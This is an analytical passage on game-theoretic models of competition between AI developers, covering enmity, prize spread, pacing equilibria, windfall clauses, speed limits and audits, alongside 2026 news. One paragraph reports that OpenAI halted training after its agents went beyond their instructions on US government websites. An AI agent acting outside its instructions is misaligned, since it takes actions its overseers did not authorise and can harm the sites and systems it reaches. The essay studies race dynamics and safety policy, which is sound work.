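A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, much of it worked out with Nuño Sempere, argues that competition doesn't always push developers to cut corners on safety. A team may think a rival's safe AI would serve its values better than a disaster it caused itself. If so, it may decide that a better chance of winning isn't worth the loss of safety.

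The 2013 model already allows for this through e. At e = 0.3, a rival's safe AI is worth 0.7 to a team, while its own AI with a 40% chance of disaster is worth only 0.6. But the rival's AI may not be safe either. If both teams would take the same risks, a team with any enmity prefers to win, and the race continues, though less fiercely than at e = 1.

The post's own rule covers rivals who take different risks. A team should move resources from safety to speed only if

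(proportional fall in safety) / (proportional rise in the chance of winning) < (proportional loss if the rival wins)

When both teams are equally safe, the right-hand side is e, and in the no-information case the rule leads back to s = K/(en). When the rival is much safer, the right-hand side can be negative. At e = 0.3, a team with a safety level of 0.6 would rather lose to a rival with a level of 0.9 than win, so it has no reason to give up safety for speed.

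A reckless rival has the opposite effect. In another of the post's examples, a team is behind a reckless rival and can raise its chance of winning to one half by becoming equally reckless. With a commenter's correction, the example shows that even a team with no enmity, which cares only about avoiding a disaster, should cut corners until its chance of winning reaches 25%. Goodwill toward rivals is therefore not enough to keep a team fully cautious unless the rivals are careful too.

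According to the post, the sharpest incentives come from the rule that the higher score always wins, since a tiny cut in safety can then win the entire prize. One commenter argued that real races mostly lack this all-or-nothing rule, because nobody knows who will win and a runner-up can still do well, so more information is probably not a problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support this only for races of low decisiveness. In their example, public information becomes the more dangerous case at about m = 6, where a team with a lead of 0.1 still loses more than a third of the time.

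Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply a similar argument to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C. They present their assumption that C can exceed 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. But the 2013 model can represent the same preferences, because only the relative distances between the three payoffs matter. Rescaling the payoffs gives an enmity of e = W/(1 + C). For example, if W = 1 and a disaster is nine times as bad as a win is good (C = 9), enmity is 0.1.

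The game changes because the winner is uncertain and each state has only two options. It can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. Under the paper's formulas, for two equally capable states with W = 1 and a decisiveness of 10, a joint pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6. A state would pause while its rival raced only if C were at least 8.9. Between those values, pausing together and racing together are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. If decisiveness falls to 5, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

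Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. These are signs of growing concern, but none measures C, so we cannot tell from them which side of the thresholds any government is on.

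## Does AI development meet the theory's conditions?

In Lazear and Rosen's model, an employer announces the prizes, workers choose their effort once, and each bears the cost of that effort alone. AI developers have no such employer. They can watch each other and change course, and a disaster at one could ruin the others. People also disagree about whether there is a prize to win.

### The finish line

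In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the United States and China are not in a race, because a race has an end. The space race ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. A lead in AI has to be defended year after year, and a country could make it permanent only by disabling its rival for good, which would mean conquest or something close to it.

They also argue that leads don't last, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Developers can also train a model on a rival's outputs (distillation). Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with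 its models. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted decades, but those depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. AI products also have few of the network effects that keep customers with a market leader.

If all this is right, the prize spread is small and whoever wins it soon has to win it again.

The main reply is that AI can speed up AI research. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the laboratory with the best internal models makes the fastest progress on the next ones, and so pulls further ahead. They add that early entrants gain data from their users, and that customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits.

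Arbel and Tokson answer that research usually has diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity will become the bottleneck, and that followers will catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. The last point is weaker than it looks, because a constant lag in time can become a very large gap in capability if progress speeds up. Suppose a follower always stays three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the follower has 71% of the leader's capability, but if it doubles every month, the follower has 12.5%. A leader might use a gap that large to do something lasting. Who is right therefore depends on whether self-improvement would speed progress up that much before the bottlenecks slowed it down, and nobody has yet observed whether it would.

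Researchers have measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks.

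How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two recent open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

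These figures support the claim that knowledge leaks, but they are much weaker evidence about the prize. They compare open models with closed ones, whereas the race that matters may be between the first and second closed laboratories. They also cover only released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A short lead can still bring a large reward. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even as open ones improve, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This looks more like a series of short tournaments, each with its own prize, than one race. In the tournament condition, effort depends on the prize spread multiplied by the density at a tie. Fast leakage may shrink the spread, but it also keeps the contestants close together, where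 a little extra speed is most likely to change who is ahead. We can't determine from lag data alone which effect is larger.

Coming first may even be a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues analyze a model in which two firms with similar technology decide whether to deploy now or test for longer. If one deploys, the other learns whether the technology is safe. With a strong first-mover advantage and good private testing, both firms may deploy too early. But when testing is imprecise and the two technologies share the same flaws, each may wait for the other to take the risk. A tournament model with a fixed prize for first place omits this reason to wait.

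### Responding to rivals

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger until a firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. Once that happens, a disaster can occur at any time and would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

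The firms can race forever, or they can pace, which means advancing together at speed g and staying safe. Let h be the hazard of racing, the rate at which a disaster would arrive, expressed as a single constant. For firms that start level and just within the safe limit:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
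- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both are better off racing than pacing together if the hazard is below that amount. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down too. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

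With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither will if it expects the other to race. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.75 and the hazard stays at 0.9, the cutoffs drop to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range in which trust matters exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other. In this respect, β plays the same role as the prize spread.

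Pacing also has to start in time. A leader slightly past the safe limit will pause, even though its rival catches up meanwhile. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader would lose more than it gains by waiting, so it keeps racing.

The results above assume each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead if both then race. In the middle range of hazards, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff. It can survive any lag if the hazard is above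 the upper cutoff, though racing also remains possible there.

The paper suggests letting outside evaluators into the laboratories to report on models that are not yet public. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead advise keeping capabilities secret late in a race. The advice differs because secrecy in their one-shot model can keep a leader from learning that a rival is close, while secrecy here hides a broken agreement. Which advice is better depends on whether there is an agreement to protect.

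Real developers plan for what their rivals might do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. If rivals value OpenAI's caution, the prospect of losing it could give them a reason to be careful, much as the threat of a future race can hold firms to a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If they don't, one reckless release could lead OpenAI to loosen its standards too. The clause also applies only after a release, so it doesn't address a rival that is neglecting safety in private.

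In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Earlier that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought such an agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming training concerned its own safeguards, not its rivals' actions.

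OpenAI's halt shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone, which is hard to reconcile with the bleakest versions of the race. But it is weak evidence that such a developer would accept losing. According to Condon, the halt was OpenAI's second in three months, so the first cannot have lasted long, and a short delay may do little harm to a company's position. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers. Moreover, a brief slowdown is consistent with the racing models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when hazards are high, a firm gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never stops.

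### A disaster is shared

In Lazear and Rosen's model, excess effort tires only the worker who makes it, and workers can refuse to enter a contest that would leave them worse off on average. An AI developer that moves too fast also endangers its rivals, so refusing to compete does not protect a developer in the same way.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show why AI firms may keep racing for a prize with a negative expected value. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to a firm, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −2 to every firm, whoever causes it. If the winner's AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, winning is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a firm would prefer that there were no race. But if a rival wins,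 the firm gets −0.8, whether it competed or quit. Winning is still worth 0.6 more than losing, so the firm keeps racing.

Dziuda similarly says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms that will suffer a catastrophe whether or not they compete "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. They may want rules that limit every firm, including their own.

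In this model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total toward speed. Below a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value, and giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer because the firm spends some of them on protecting that value. Above that number, the expected value is negative and extra resources raise the risk. Restricting computing power could therefore make the outcome less safe in an industry with only a few developers.

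Gan tries to quantify the harm from racing. In the main example, three laboratories pass through a "takeoff period," from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. When they race, they devote half and take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they devote 0.06% and take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. This rule counts only the laboratories' own losses, so one that also counted the public's might be stricter still.

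Two forces produce the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. One is the contest for a commercial prize, and the other is that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the industry. Each force makes the other worse, so their shares of the gap depend on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the uncounted danger accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

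These percentages follow from assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest's share is therefore whatever part of that assumed speed the other forces don't account for.

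The fitted contest is only moderately decisive. A three-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 1.25, and a one-year head start by 2.5. The results are very sensitive to the strength of the contest. Halving the fitted strength lowers research to 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 49%, while doubling it raises research to its ceiling of 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race. The model is more useful for showing how the two forces combine than for estimating the size of either.

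### No employer to set the prizes

An employer who sets too wide a prize spread suffers the consequences. In AI, customers, investors and governments all affect what the leader gains, but none of them sets the gap between first and second place to account for the harm a disaster would cause.

The closest substitute is a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit that AI brings them. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add one to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize to causes that all the firms value to some extent. Let d measure how little they value those donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (no better than a disaster). The clause has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity from e to

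e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

With e = 0.5 and d = 0.2, pledging half the prize cuts effective enmity to about 0.28. Pledging all of it cuts enmity to zero, so nobody has a reason to skimp on safety. This applies Lazear's case for narrower pay differences to a race in which the unwanted behavior is skimping on safety.

Firms might even agree to a clause that gives away the entire prize. With two firms, K = 2, e = 0.5 and public information, each firm expects to gain from the clause if d is at most about 0.4. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67. Firms would then sign even if they valued the donations less than a rival's victory.

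The agreement's weak point is that the winner might not pay. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to leave the agreement as they learn who is ahead, but that finding covers only the period before somebody wins. Afterwards the danger has passed and the winner has a strong incentive to keep the money. It may also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. If rivals foresee this, the clause does not reduce the pressure to race. The model also assumes that the prize can be divided and handed over, which is plausible for profits but much less so for military power.

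A common speed limit restricts how laboratories can compete without changing the prize, but it loses most of its effect unless it binds every laboratory. When a single laboratory in Gan's example slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of the reduction achieved when all three laboratories obey the limit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's credible commitment to slow down, because rivals in their model slow down too. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint may produce no response, or may make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every laboratory keeps whether or not it wins.

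A milder limit, which could delay arrival by no more than a year, would still help. Gan puts the risk under it at 47%. But every participant would still gain by secretly going faster, so enforcement needs the kind of visibility into laboratories that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. An agreement among competitors to slow down may also raise antitrust questions, and a national limit does not bind foreign developers. President Trump cited foreign competition in September 2026, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, Condon reports.

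Gan finds that complete openness would work as well as a speed limit. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each one's research would advance them all together. This is the extreme case of the leaky knowledge that Arbel and Tokson describe. Real leaks take months, which leaves time to profit from a lead. Immediate publication would also give the findings to developers outside the agreement.

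The existing agreement between AI companies does not limit the speed of development. In late September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, sets no penalties.

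In Gan's model, audits do not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. They could still make the race less deadly. If audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would not fall further because the laboratories would also go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common speed limit, the chance would be about 4%. Audits might do more if their results showed rivals how advanced each company's unreleased models were, since that would make a shared pace easier to keep, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results.
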